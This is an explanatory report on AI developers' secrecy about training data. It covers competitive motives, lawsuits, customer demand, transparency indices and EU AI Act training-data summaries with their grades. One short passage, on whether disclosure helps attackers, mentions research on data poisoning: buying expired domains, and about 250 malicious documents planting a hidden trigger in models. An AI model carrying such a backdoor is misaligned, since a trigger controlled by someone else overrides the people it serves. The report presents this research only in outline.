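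| *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* | Li and colleagues' dataset and rephrased text | 13.8 and 14.6 on an average of tests, against 8.8 for low-quality web text |
| *Data Darwinism Part II* | Li and colleagues' dataset and automatically designed cleaning | 42.4 and 44.1 on an average of 18 tests |
| *Edu-QuRating* | Penedo and colleagues' educational pages and a stricter filter | 38.1% and 39.6% on an average of nine tests |

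These are big effects. Li and colleagues trained a model that beat Meta's similar-sized Llama 2 by five points on MMLU with a seventh of the computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most progress in AI software, though it warns that the estimates are extremely uncertain.

The details that mattered were also hard to guess. Li and colleagues got their best result by training their filter on examples of instructions with answers, along with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The resulting model averaged 41.0 on 22 tests, compared with 37.5 when the filter was trained on a more obvious mix of Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to, which is roughly what OpenAI said it had used for GPT-3. Human judgements of quality were of limited help in finding good data, so a rival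 couldn't have worked out the recipe just by reading web pages.

Penedo and colleagues had a similar surprise when they removed every page that appeared in more than one of their 96 crawls. They expected this deduplication to help, but it made little difference. In one crawl from 2013, the 10% of the text they kept was worse than the 90% they removed.

Percentages on their own are less useful. Li and colleagues tested the data mix from Meta's LLaMA paper, which drew a third of its data from sources such as Wikipedia, books and code. Adding these sources improved models trained on three less well-filtered versions of Common Crawl, but made a model trained on the team's own filtered version slightly worse. A developer that published its percentages but not its filters might therefore reveal little, and could even mislead its rivals.

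### Would a rival gain much?

Other developers do copy datasets from published descriptions. In April 2023, less than two months after Meta published the LLaMA paper, the AI company Together and its partners used the paper to rebuild the training dataset and released the result as RedPajama. Three months later, Meta stopped listing its data sources. The timing fits a response to copying better than a response to the authors' lawsuit, although there is no direct evidence that RedPajama influenced Meta's decision.

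But a capable rival can often find a good recipe for itself. Penedo and colleagues trained over 70 models to develop FineWeb, using about 80,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. That would cost $160,000 at $2 an hour, the price Ai2 uses to estimate its own costs. Chen and colleagues have published a method for finding a good mix by training many tiny models on different proportions of data and using the results to predict the best proportions. Their rule of thumb would require 195 tiny models for 64 kinds of data. By a rough calculation, training those would take about a sixth of the computing power needed for the single small model they wanted to improve. The best mix also depends on which datasets a developer has, so a developer that knew a competitor's percentages would still need to run its own experiments.

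Recipes for the largest models are probably worth more than this, because they cost more to test. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) warns that experiments on small mixtures don't scale reliably. But the newest public studies have found only modest improvements over good public datasets, so a secret filter for web pages may be worth less now than in 2023. These experiments all concern pre-training, and according to *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, many of the gains of the last two years have come from reinforcement learning. The most valuable secrets may now be the tasks and scoring methods developers use for reinforcement learning.

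Secrecy better explains silence about private suppliers. Anthropic and OpenAI want data from companies in fields such as finance, biotech and energy, many of which are wary of sharing it, according to The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data*. If a developer named a willing supplier, rival developers could make that supplier their own offers. The suppliers may want secrecy too. Brown (2026), in *Customer data for AI use*, discusses Google's proposed purchase of Spirit Airlines' internal business data and points out that removing names doesn't make such data harmless to the company it came from. A manufacturer's anonymised repair records, for example, would still reveal what it had learned about predicting serious faults. But a developer could withhold the names of these few suppliers and still describe the rest of its data.

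If secrecy were the main reason for silence, developers should become more open about old models. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published GPT-4's data mix, although the model is more than three years old and many others have overtaken it. OpenAI may still use some of the methods, but it is hard to believe that it still uses the whole list of sources.

### What the open developers show

Developers other than Ai2 also publish what the leading companies withhold. Hugging Face published the full recipe for SmolLM3, a small model it released in 2025, including how the share of web text fell from 85% at the start of training to 63% at the end. In Switzerland, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus from openly available data and released the code for preparing it (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025).

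Openness hasn't prevented these developers from building good models. In Ai2's tests, the best Olmo 3 model scored 78% on a 2025 maths competition, against 71% for a model of the same size from Alibaba's Qwen 3 series, whose pre-training data is private. The Qwen model did better on hard science questions, 67% to 58%. Apertus did far worse on both, though its developers hadn't trained it to reason at length before answering.

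However, none of the three depends on selling access to a leading model. Ai2 is a nonprofit, Apertus has public backing, and Hugging Face earns money from hosting and tools, so it benefits when other people share models and datasets. Their openness shows that detailed disclosure is practical, but not what OpenAI would lose by copying them. It fits the secrecy explanation well, because the developers with the least to lose are the ones that disclose. IBM fits less well, since it sells its models and still discloses a lot.

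### Could disclosure help attackers?

A detailed list of sources could help someone poison training data by planting text or images that make a model misbehave. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a large public image dataset for about $60 by buying expired domains it linked to. Two years later, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes.

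This is a reasonable argument against publishing the exact addresses a developer will crawl next, but a bad one for refusing to name Common Crawl or Wikipedia, since attackers can safely assume that most developers use them. Openness also helps defenders. For example, outside researchers used LAION's public list to find abuse images.

Sutskever worried instead that powerful models could eventually do great harm, and he expected that developers would then have to limit information about how to build them. That could justify hiding a training recipe, but a list of books would do little to help someone build a dangerous model.

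### Do developers know what is in their data?

OpenAI didn't know everything that was in GPT-4's training data. It admitted in a footnote to its GPT-4 report that it had "inadvertently mixed" parts of BIG-bench, a collection of test questions, into the training set. It found this by checking the data for test questions, and then left BIG-bench out of its results. So its records were imperfect, but it could search the data when it had a reason to.

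Licence records are much worse. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and lawyers, audited more than 1,800 public text datasets, mostly of the kind developers use for fine-tuning. Popular hosting sites gave no licence for over 70% of them. The licences they did give had error rates above 50%, and the correct licence was often more restrictive. The auditors cut the share without a licence to about 30% by tracing the datasets back to their creators, so much of the missing information existed but had to be tracked down.

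The group's later audit of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets found that even a correct dataset licence can omit restrictions set by the original sources. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, yet over 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that restricted commercial use. A developer could check the licence on every dataset it downloaded and still unknowingly break the original websites' terms. These audits are good evidence that developers would struggle to give a full account of licences, although the audits covered public datasets and not companies' private records.

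Poor record-keeping can't explain why developers don't disclose their data mix, because any developer that can repeat a training run must have a record of the datasets, their proportions and the filters.

### What reporting would cost

A developer could presumably write up its main sources and their proportions in a few days, since it already has the information. Labelling every page would take more computing power, but would cost little compared with training a model. Penedo and colleagues ran their educational classifier over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb in 6,000 chip-hours. At Ai2's price per chip-hour, that would cost $12,000, less than half a percent of Ai2's $2.75 million estimate for training its larger Olmo 3 model. Sorting pages by subject might cost about the same, and counting how much text came from each domain would be cheaper.

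Identifying the owner of every work would be far more expensive, because people would have to look for information that often isn't on the page. This is a good reason for a developer not to publish a complete list of rightsholders, but it doesn't excuse describing the entire dataset in one sentence.

Reporting costs don't appear to be the main obstacle to disclosure. If they were, small developers should disclose the least, because they have fewer customers to spread the cost over. But Writer and AI21 Labs, which are tiny compared with Google, both wrote reports for the 2025 Transparency Index and scored well above Google and OpenAI. For a large developer, the main expense is probably the time its lawyers spend working out how a rival or plaintiff could use each sentence.

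## Do customers and public rankings reward disclosure?

Developers that sell mainly to businesses disclose more about their training data, and some say their customers asked them to. But a developer can instead answer those customers privately or promise to cover their legal costs, neither of which informs the public. In 2024, the Foundation Model Transparency Index led developers to disclose a lot of new information, but little of it was about training data.

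### Which customers care?

Wan and colleagues grouped the 13 developers in the 2025 Index by how they sell their models. Business-facing developers offer only an API, a connection that lets other companies build the model into their software. Consumer-facing developers offer only a mobile app, and mixed developers offer both. The data points in the table are the sum of each group's results on data acquisition and data properties.

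| Customers | Developers | Average score | Average data points, out of 17 | Wrote their own report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM, Writer | 68 | 9.8 | 4 of 4 |
| Both | Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | 30 | 2.0 | 2 of 7 |
| Consumers | Meta, Midjourney | 23 | 2.5 | 1 of 2 |

The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, are all business-facing. Across the 34 indicators about inputs, which include computing power as well as data, the business-facing group earned about five times as many points as the other developers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a company building a model into its product takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants assurances about the data. Someone choosing a chatbot can do much less with a list of datasets. Shen and colleagues point out that even consumers who want to favour companies that pay data workers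 fairly cannot check which ones do.

Customers probably don't explain the whole gap. On 59% of the input indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned any points, and all the business-facing developers wrote one. But Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote reports and averaged 3.3 points on data, so among companies that wrote reports, the business-facing ones still disclosed about three times as much.

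Amazon doesn't fit the customer explanation well, because it is business-facing but scored only two points for data disclosure, fewer than Google or Meta. It is also the only one of the four business-facing companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the biggest developers. None of the Forum's five members in the Index scored more than five points for data disclosure. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs may disclose more because rivals have less to gain by copying them. The Index includes too few business-facing companies to distinguish this explanation from customer demand.

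The sample also leaves out companies that refused to take part. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, declined in 2025. One company that declined told the researchers that this type of transparency wasn't appropriate for developers focused on business customers.

Such a company may still answer its customers' questions. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they joined the 2024 Index because customers wanted to understand how transparent the products were. Others said they were much more open with customers than with the public. Private answers could prevent unraveling in public, because a developer with good data can show it to each large customer under a confidentiality agreement and get the reward for disclosure without informing rivals or copyright lawyers.

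### What IBM disclosed, and why it could afford to

IBM scored 95 overall and earned all 17 points for data. In answers published in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, it named its five largest public sources, including the similar datasets FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline, and four suppliers of licensed data: OntoChem, Webhose, the engineering society IEEE, and Scale. IBM said that it removes material from blocklisted sites known for piracy, doesn't train on prompts from its business platform, and has given an outside auditor access to the data.

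A developer can get a perfect data score and still leave gaps in what it discloses. IBM estimated that 40% of its documents were about finance and business and 7% were code, but it calculated these shares before deciding how heavily to sample each source, so they don't show the mix it used for training. IBM also earned no point in 2024 for the licence status of its data, because the scorers found its answer unclear (Stanford CRFM, *IBM*), and the 2025 edition dropped that question. A novelist couldn't find out from IBM's answers whether her book was in the data.

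IBM has less to lose from disclosure than most developers. It earns its money from software and services for large organisations, and it gives its Granite models away under a permissive licence. Anyone can download FineWeb, so IBM revealed little to competitors by naming it. Many of IBM's customers, such as banks, also have to justify their choice of supplier to regulators.

IBM uses this openness as a selling point. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, Heiko Ludwig, a researcher who manages the data platforms for Granite, says the pitch to customers has always been "Here is how the sausage is made." IBM has since released machine-readable descriptions of its models and datasets, which customers can use to check models against their own security policies (IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*). It has also continued to disclose details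 about its training data. Kili Technology's *Data Story* uses IBM's documents to break down the training data for Granite 4.2, released in August 2026, stage by stage.

But IBM's article is marketing, and it offers no evidence that openness wins sales. It also claims that IBM's researchers avoided copyrighted content. This can't be literally true, because FineWeb comes from Common Crawl, where nearly every page is under copyright.

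### Two developers that disclosed nothing

Mistral and Midjourney earned none of the 34 points on inputs. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes Mistral's policy from the company's help site: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." Mistral is a problem for the customer explanation because it, too, sells to many businesses. It is in the mixed group only because it also has a consumer app. If its business customers want to know about its training data, they either ask privately or buy anyway.

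Midjourney's silence about its training data is easier to explain because it sells image generation largely to individuals, who have little use for a list of datasets, and because Disney and Universal are suing it.

Both companies have published only a little more since EU law required it. Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports more than a billion images but names no dataset. Midjourney cites confidentiality obligations in the field for its crawler's name. Mistral's summary for a smaller model does not list crawled domains, and AI Accountability Lab's *Ministral 3 3B* assessment grades it C for transparency.

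### Indemnities instead of information

Many large developers offer business customers an indemnity, a promise to pay if someone sues the customer over the product. For example, in commercial terms that took effect in January 2024, Anthropic promised to defend paying customers against claims that their authorised use of its models, or the output, infringed intellectual property, and to pay any judgment or approved settlement. The promise covered claims about the data Anthropic had used for training. It excluded claims arising from the customer's own inputs, changes the customer made to the output, or uses the customer should have known were infringing.

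A customer that worries only about being sued may well prefer an indemnity from the developer to disclosure. Even with a full list of datasets, it would need lawyers to estimate the risk. Suppose that a model's disputed data gives a customer a 1% chance of losing $2 million in court, an expected loss of $20,000. Without an indemnity, the customer should be willing to pay up to about $20,000 more for a similar model with clean data. With a full indemnity, it has no reason to pay extra, so a developer gains nothing from this customer by proving that its data is clean.

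An indemnity can also convey information, because it should cost more to offer if the data is bad. Grossman's 1981 paper on unraveling covered warranties for the same reason. But the signal is weak here because copyright owners have mostly sued developers, not their customers, so even a developer with terrible data can offer an indemnity cheaply.

Indemnities don't help a novelist, or a company that needs to know whether a hiring tool learned from biased data. An indemnity is also worth only what the developer can afford to pay, so a small developer may need to disclose more to reassure the same customer. A developer can offer both an indemnity and detailed disclosure, as IBM does.

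### Do other buyers and investors ask?

The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, created an "AI FactSheet" with 23 open-ended questions for vendors to answer on matters such as data sources and testing. More than 300 public bodies use it. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 vendors and officials and examined 39 completed forms. The officials often wanted help assessing risks, but vendors tended to see the form as marketing or a low-risk obligation, and their answers often lacked the detail governments needed.

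Vendors have to complete the form to join the coalition, but its reviewers mainly check whether the answers are complete, not whether they are accurate. Kuehnert and colleagues found that legal risk, competition and a lack of reward for detailed answers discouraged openness. Eight of the nine vendor representatives they interviewed worked at companies with 50 people or fewer. A company that small may be building on someone else's model, and if so, it probably couldn't describe its training data.

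People who download free models don't seem to avoid undocumented ones. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that the share going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 was the most downloaded model less than a year old in August 2025, and it had earned three of the Index's 17 points for data disclosure.

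This doesn't prove that users are indifferent to disclosure. Most downloads before late 2022 were of small models for tasks such as classifying text, and Longpre and colleagues found that the kinds of model people download have changed a great deal since then. Users may also like documentation but prefer a more capable model, though for a developer deciding whether to disclose, the result is much the same as if users were indifferent.

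Some investors have pushed for more disclosure. In December 2024, the National Legal and Policy Center, a shareholder group, asked Microsoft to report on the risks of how it obtains training data. The proposal failed, though it won a substantial share of the vote, roughly a third. Microsoft declined to take part in the Index the following year.

### What the Index changed

The Index clearly increased disclosure in 2024. All 14 developers released new information, on 16.6 indicators on average. This information earned AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer about half of their points. OpenAI's only addition was a comment about detecting AI-generated content. Much of the new information concerned data labour, computing power and usage policies, while most companies still disclosed nothing about copyright and licences.

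The next year, the number of companies writing reports fell from 14 to seven. Only four of the missing seven clearly received a new request. Microsoft declined it, Stability AI didn't respond, and Anthropic and Mistral didn't submit reports. Wan and colleagues don't name the other three, Adept, Aleph Alpha and the StarCoder group, among the companies contacted in 2025. The researchers had more trouble recruiting new companies, none of which agreed to write a report. One company said its team was too busy.

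Companies still respond to the prospect of a bad score. After seeing their draft results in 2025, they clarified or updated their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, which raised the average score by almost ten points. Anthropic and DeepSeek took part at this stage, although neither had written a report. The process also led some companies to reveal how they protect their models from theft. But Anthropic gave the same one-sentence answer on 27 of the 100 indicators, that the information was proprietary.

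The five Frontier Model Forum members all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. A falling score does not obviously hurt them either. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, OpenAI fell from second to fifth, yet Wan and colleagues describe it as the most valuable private company in the world. Its investors and customers presumably cared far more about what its models could do than about its score.

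### Certificates and labels

Certification could let a developer prove that it had permission for all the copyrighted work it used, without publishing the details of its training data. Fairly Trained, a nonprofit founded by the former Stability AI executive Ed Newton-Rex, certifies models that meet this standard. It launched in January 2024 with nine certified companies, most of them in music. That March, it certified KL3M, a language model for legal work.

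No model trained on an ordinary web crawl can qualify for the certificate, which rules out even IBM's Granite. The certificate therefore separates a few specialist developers from everyone else. It can't start the chain of disclosure that the theory predicts, because neither OpenAI nor Google has one, so it doesn't help a customer compare them.

In 2024 the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies that includes IBM, took a less demanding approach by publishing a standard label for datasets. The label records where the data came from, how it was collected and what uses are allowed. Companies can attach it to data they buy and sell without making the label public. Wide adoption would improve developers' records and make a future disclosure law cheaper to follow, but outsiders can't easily tell how many companies use the labels.

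Hugging Face offers a simpler, public label, a tag that lists the datasets behind a model. Only 7.1% of the site's 1.9 million models had such a tag, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). Many of the site's models are probably experiments that hardly anyone uses, since fewer than 8% had received a single "like", so the 7.1% figure is poor evidence about major developers. But adding a tag takes about a minute, and most people who upload models evidently see no reason to do it.

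## What did developers publish once the European Union required it?

For months after an EU law required them to describe their training data, leading AI developers published almost nothing new. Most of their summaries appeared shortly before August 2026, when the EU could start fining them, so the threat of fines seems to have prompted publication. The summaries don't yet seem to reveal much, and they usually leave out the most useful item, a list of the websites the developer crawled. Some small open projects completed the same form earlier and more fully.

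### What the form requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires any developer that puts a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other duties but not from this one. All developers covered by the article must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage of training.

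| Part of the form | What the developer must publish | What it can omit |
|---|---|---|
| Size and type | One of three broad size ranges each for text, images, audio and video; types of content; languages; date of the newest data | Exact amounts and the data mix |
| Public datasets | Names of "large" datasets, with links; a general description of the others | Names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences from rightsholders, and for which media | Who the rightsholders are |
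| Other private data | Names of the main datasets if they are publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that aren't publicly known |
| Crawled data | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domains | The other 90% of domains, and individual works |
| User data | Whether it trained on users' interactions or data from its other services, and which services | How much it used |
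| Synthetic data | Names of the general-purpose models that generated it, if they are on the market; information about any others | How much it used |
| Other data | A description of anything else, such as digitised books or examples people were paid to write | Names of suppliers |
| Opt-outs | How it respects owners who have reserved their rights | |
| Illegal content | A general description of how it avoids or removes such content | Details of its internal methods |

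A public dataset is "large" if it supplies more than 3% of the public data of its type, measured after filtering. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name every dataset that supplied more than 300 billion. If it used fewer than 34 datasets, at least one must be large, because 33 datasets at 3% each add up to only 99%.

The 10% rule ranks domains by how much content the developer took from each. A developer that crawled 5 million domains would have to list 500,000, although smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The list would almost certainly include a big newspaper but probably not a novelist's personal site. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell the owner of an unlisted site, on request, whether they used it.

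This rule has a large gap because it covers only pages that the developer crawled or had someone crawl for it. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that took all its web text from there would have to name Common Crawl but wouldn't have to list any domains.

The wording is also confusing, because the form requires a "list" of domains but the explanatory notice describes it as a summary in "narrative form". MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the rule's scope. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is clearer and tells rightsholders to expect a list of the top 10% of all domains scraped.

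The section on opt-outs exists because EU copyright law generally lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved that right. Many owners do this through robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website crawlers should not visit.

The Commission deliberately left out the information that rivals would value most, so developers don't have to reveal the proportions of their data or how they select data to make a model more capable. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that such laws won't produce accountability while the practices and reasoning behind datasets stay hidden. That criticism fits the Commission's form, but those practices are also what developers have the best case for keeping secret.

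### Deadlines and fines

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, nine days after the Commission published the form. Developers must publish a summary by the day they release a new model in the EU. They have until 2 August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025, and only those summaries can leave gaps, provided the developer explains why the information is unavailable or too hard to retrieve.

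The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. That is far less than the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay over pirated books, so a developer that expected publishing a domain list to lead to a similar lawsuit might prefer to risk the fine. But in serious cases the AI Office can also have a model taken off the market, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

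The AI Office checks whether a developer has completed the form properly, but not whether the training data includes a particular work, so a novelist can't ask it to check for her book.

### A year without penalties

The gap between the duty and its enforcement makes a useful, if imperfect, test of whether a legal duty is enough without penalties.

| Date | Summaries found | Developers that had published one |
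|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 | Hugging Face, the Swiss group behind Apertus, Poland's SpeakLeash, Bria AI, and Microsoft (an incomplete document) |
| Early August 2026 | 39 | Also OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, among others |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | Also DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent, among others |

OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty to publish a summary of training data began, with one sentence about the model's training data. Google and Mistral released major models later in 2025 with a paragraph each. All three companies had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers, and Open Future points out that signing it meant acknowledging the duty. Open Future suggests that the companies were playing "a game of chicken", each waiting for another to publish the first full summary.

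In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe the search that found the first five. They looked in model repositories, legal pages and technical reports, and found nothing from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that month that they were still working to understand the requirements. Mistral didn't reply.

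The Commission published the form very late, so confusion was a reasonable excuse for the first few weeks. It is much less convincing after five months, by which time the Apertus team had managed to complete it. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) makes the same point about small teams in general.

In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard compared summaries for 11 models in July 2026 and attributed most of the gaps to a more innocent cause, the later deadline for older models. That deadline can't explain the lack of disclosure about GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Mistral's new models, which all came out after the requirement took effect.

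OpenAI's dates are better evidence than the totals because they show one company's behaviour before and after enforcement began. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), the model went on the EU market on 23 April 2026, so the summary was due that day. The earliest version on record is dated 26 June, and the current one 29 July. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), which covers an older model, is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first major model after fines became possible, on 3 September and dated its summary 2 September.

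The number of summaries rose from 39 to 80, but Microsoft alone published 20 of the 80. Some of these were for models as old as Phi-1, from 2023, whose summaries weren't due until 2027.

### Two summaries compared

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and the information on Apertus cover the same fields but differ greatly in how useful they are to readers.

| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus |
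|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names Common Crawl, but no version; describes the others in general terms | Only public datasets in fixed versions, mostly from Common Crawl |
| Licensed data | Neither yes nor no | None |
| Crawled data | Names the crawler, GPTBot; gives types of site but no domains | None for the first version |
| User data | From products such as ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, subject to users' settings | None |
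| Opt-outs | Respects robots.txt instructions to GPTBot | Respects opt-outs even for pages collected earlier |

Schlag (2026), a researcher on the Apertus project, reports that respecting the opt-outs removed 8% of its English data and 4% of the rest. OpenAI describes its opt-out policy but doesn't say how much data it removed.

OpenAI's list of public datasets is probably incomplete. OpenAI ticked the boxes for public datasets of text, images, audio and video, but named only one dataset, text from Common Crawl. The list could comply with the 3% rule only if OpenAI had used at least 34 public datasets for each of the other three media. That is possible, but nothing in the form suggests it.

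The question about licensing needs only a yes or a no. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and explained that its partnerships "may include" rights to show partners' content to users or access to private archives. It also said that it doesn't form partnerships solely to get publicly available data. OpenAI may have been trying to protect its fair-use defence, because a plain yes could help publishers argue that a market for training licences exists.

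The crawling dates are also unclear. OpenAI gives the period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026 and names GPTBot as its only crawler, but the company was founded in December 2015 and introduced GPTBot in 2023. Either someone else collected the earliest pages or the dates mean something different, and OpenAI doesn't explain which in the summary.

OpenAI also answered "no" when asked whether it had trained GPT-6 Astra on users' interactions with the model, and "yes" for interactions with its other products, including ChatGPT. The first answer may be literally true, since the public couldn't have used the model before its release. But someone who read only that answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on people's chats.

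The section on synthetic data is more informative. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources, although it also mentions third-party models without naming them. It is vaguer about illegal content, saying that its screening "may include" measures such as keyword rules and automated classifiers.

The comparison makes Apertus look somewhat better than it is, because a project with no licences, user data or crawler of its own can truthfully answer "no" to much of the form. Its disclosure got worse when it could no longer answer "no" about crawlers. AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* notes that the newer summary declares their use but gives no further details.

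Readers learn little about either kind of developer from the size ranges. Maynard found that Hugging Face's SmolLM3, with only 3 billion parameters, falls in the same top range for text as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, because the range starts at 10 trillion tokens and has no upper limit.

### How researchers graded the summaries

Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin that now grades summaries as they appear. Their method, developed with Gahntz, splits the form into 242 measures, counting the developer's name and contact details separately, for example. The researchers score each measure 0, 0.5 or 1, then multiply the score by a weight from 1 to 25, based on how important they think the information is (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Methodology*).

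The researchers graded transparency and usefulness separately. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade reflects whether people can find the information and understand it well enough to act on it. An A+ requires 95%, a C requires 50%, and a D+, which the researchers label "inadequate", covers scores in the forties.

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
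|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3 | B+ | B+ |
| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Midjourney, image and video models | D | D+ |

These grades come from AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which had graded 64 of the 80 summaries by early December. Ten summaries, none from a leading developer, earned at least a B+ on both measures. All 17 graded summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness.

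By design, the method favors people who want to enforce their rights. The researchers count optional fields as mandatory, so a developer can obey the law and still lose points. In AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), OpenAI lost points for using the wrong date format and for giving a general business address. Blankvoort and colleagues chose the weights themselves and acknowledge that they didn't test the method with developers, rightsholders or regulators. Mozilla, which campaigns on AI transparency, funded the work and employs Gahntz. For the first five summaries, one researcher scored them and another checked the scores, which is weaker than two people scoring independently.

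The grades can also be too generous. GPT-5.5 scored 73% for transparency on crawled data without listing any domains, because the missing list mostly lowered its usefulness score. Developers with simpler data also have an advantage, since questions that don't apply to them don't count. Bria AI, which trains only on licensed images, scored 95% for usefulness in the first assessment even though the form requires very little information about licensed data.

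The most important criticism, regardless of the scoring, is about what the summaries leave out. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most of those using Common Crawl hadn't said which version, so outsiders couldn't look up which pages it contained. Mistral hadn't named its crawler, and a website needs that name to block it. xAI's summary for its Grok model didn't mention removing child sexual abuse material, although the form gives this as an example of illegal content.

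The missing domain lists help explain why developers stay silent. The form protects their proportions and methods, so developers that feared only their rivals would have had relatively little to lose by completing it. Yet they consistently withhold the domain list, the answer most useful to a publisher deciding whether to sue. This fits a fear of lawsuits better than a fear of competition. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a ranked list would also show rivals which sites a developer had crawled most heavily, though rivals would learn little if all the lists looked much the same.

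The count of missing summaries is less certain than the faults in the published ones. The count rose from about 20 models in August to 46 in December, but the Lab calls its analysis preliminary and says summaries are very hard to find. It found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's almost by accident, and OpenAI links to its own from a help page. Developers can also use one summary for several models if the content is identical, so some of the models counted may not need their own. The December list may also be too short, because it includes no models from the Chinese companies Alibaba or Moonshot.

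The missing models include four from IBM and two from Writer, even though these companies were the top scorers in the 2025 Index. IBM already publishes much of the relevant information elsewhere, so it seems more likely that it simply didn't complete the form than that it was trying to hide its data. The Index and the EU form have different criteria, so a high Index score doesn't guarantee compliance with the EU requirement.

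### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that, according to a Commission spokesman, more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each request was titled "Simple request for information" but was less simple than it sounded. Mätzler describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

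In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had sent copyright questions to developers that hadn't published the form or hadn't answered its informal questions about copyright. She didn't name them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they were among those contacted. By her account, a developer that had published a vague summary and answered the informal questions might not have received a copyright request.

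Developers have said little in public about the quality of their summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues sent their first findings to four developers, and only the Apertus team responded. It accepted the criticisms and promised to take them into account in its next summary, but that summary's transparency grade fell from A to B+.

The requests may have helped persuade Chinese companies to publish summaries. In early August, the AI Accountability Lab found a summary from only one, MiniMax. By December it had also found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. The timing is consistent with this, but the Commission hasn't said whether it contacted these companies. Their summaries received mostly poor grades.

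A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine if it ignores that too. The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", and by early December it didn't appear to have fined anyone over a summary. It also has more urgent work. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the year's safety incidents, not training data, as the first real test of the rules.

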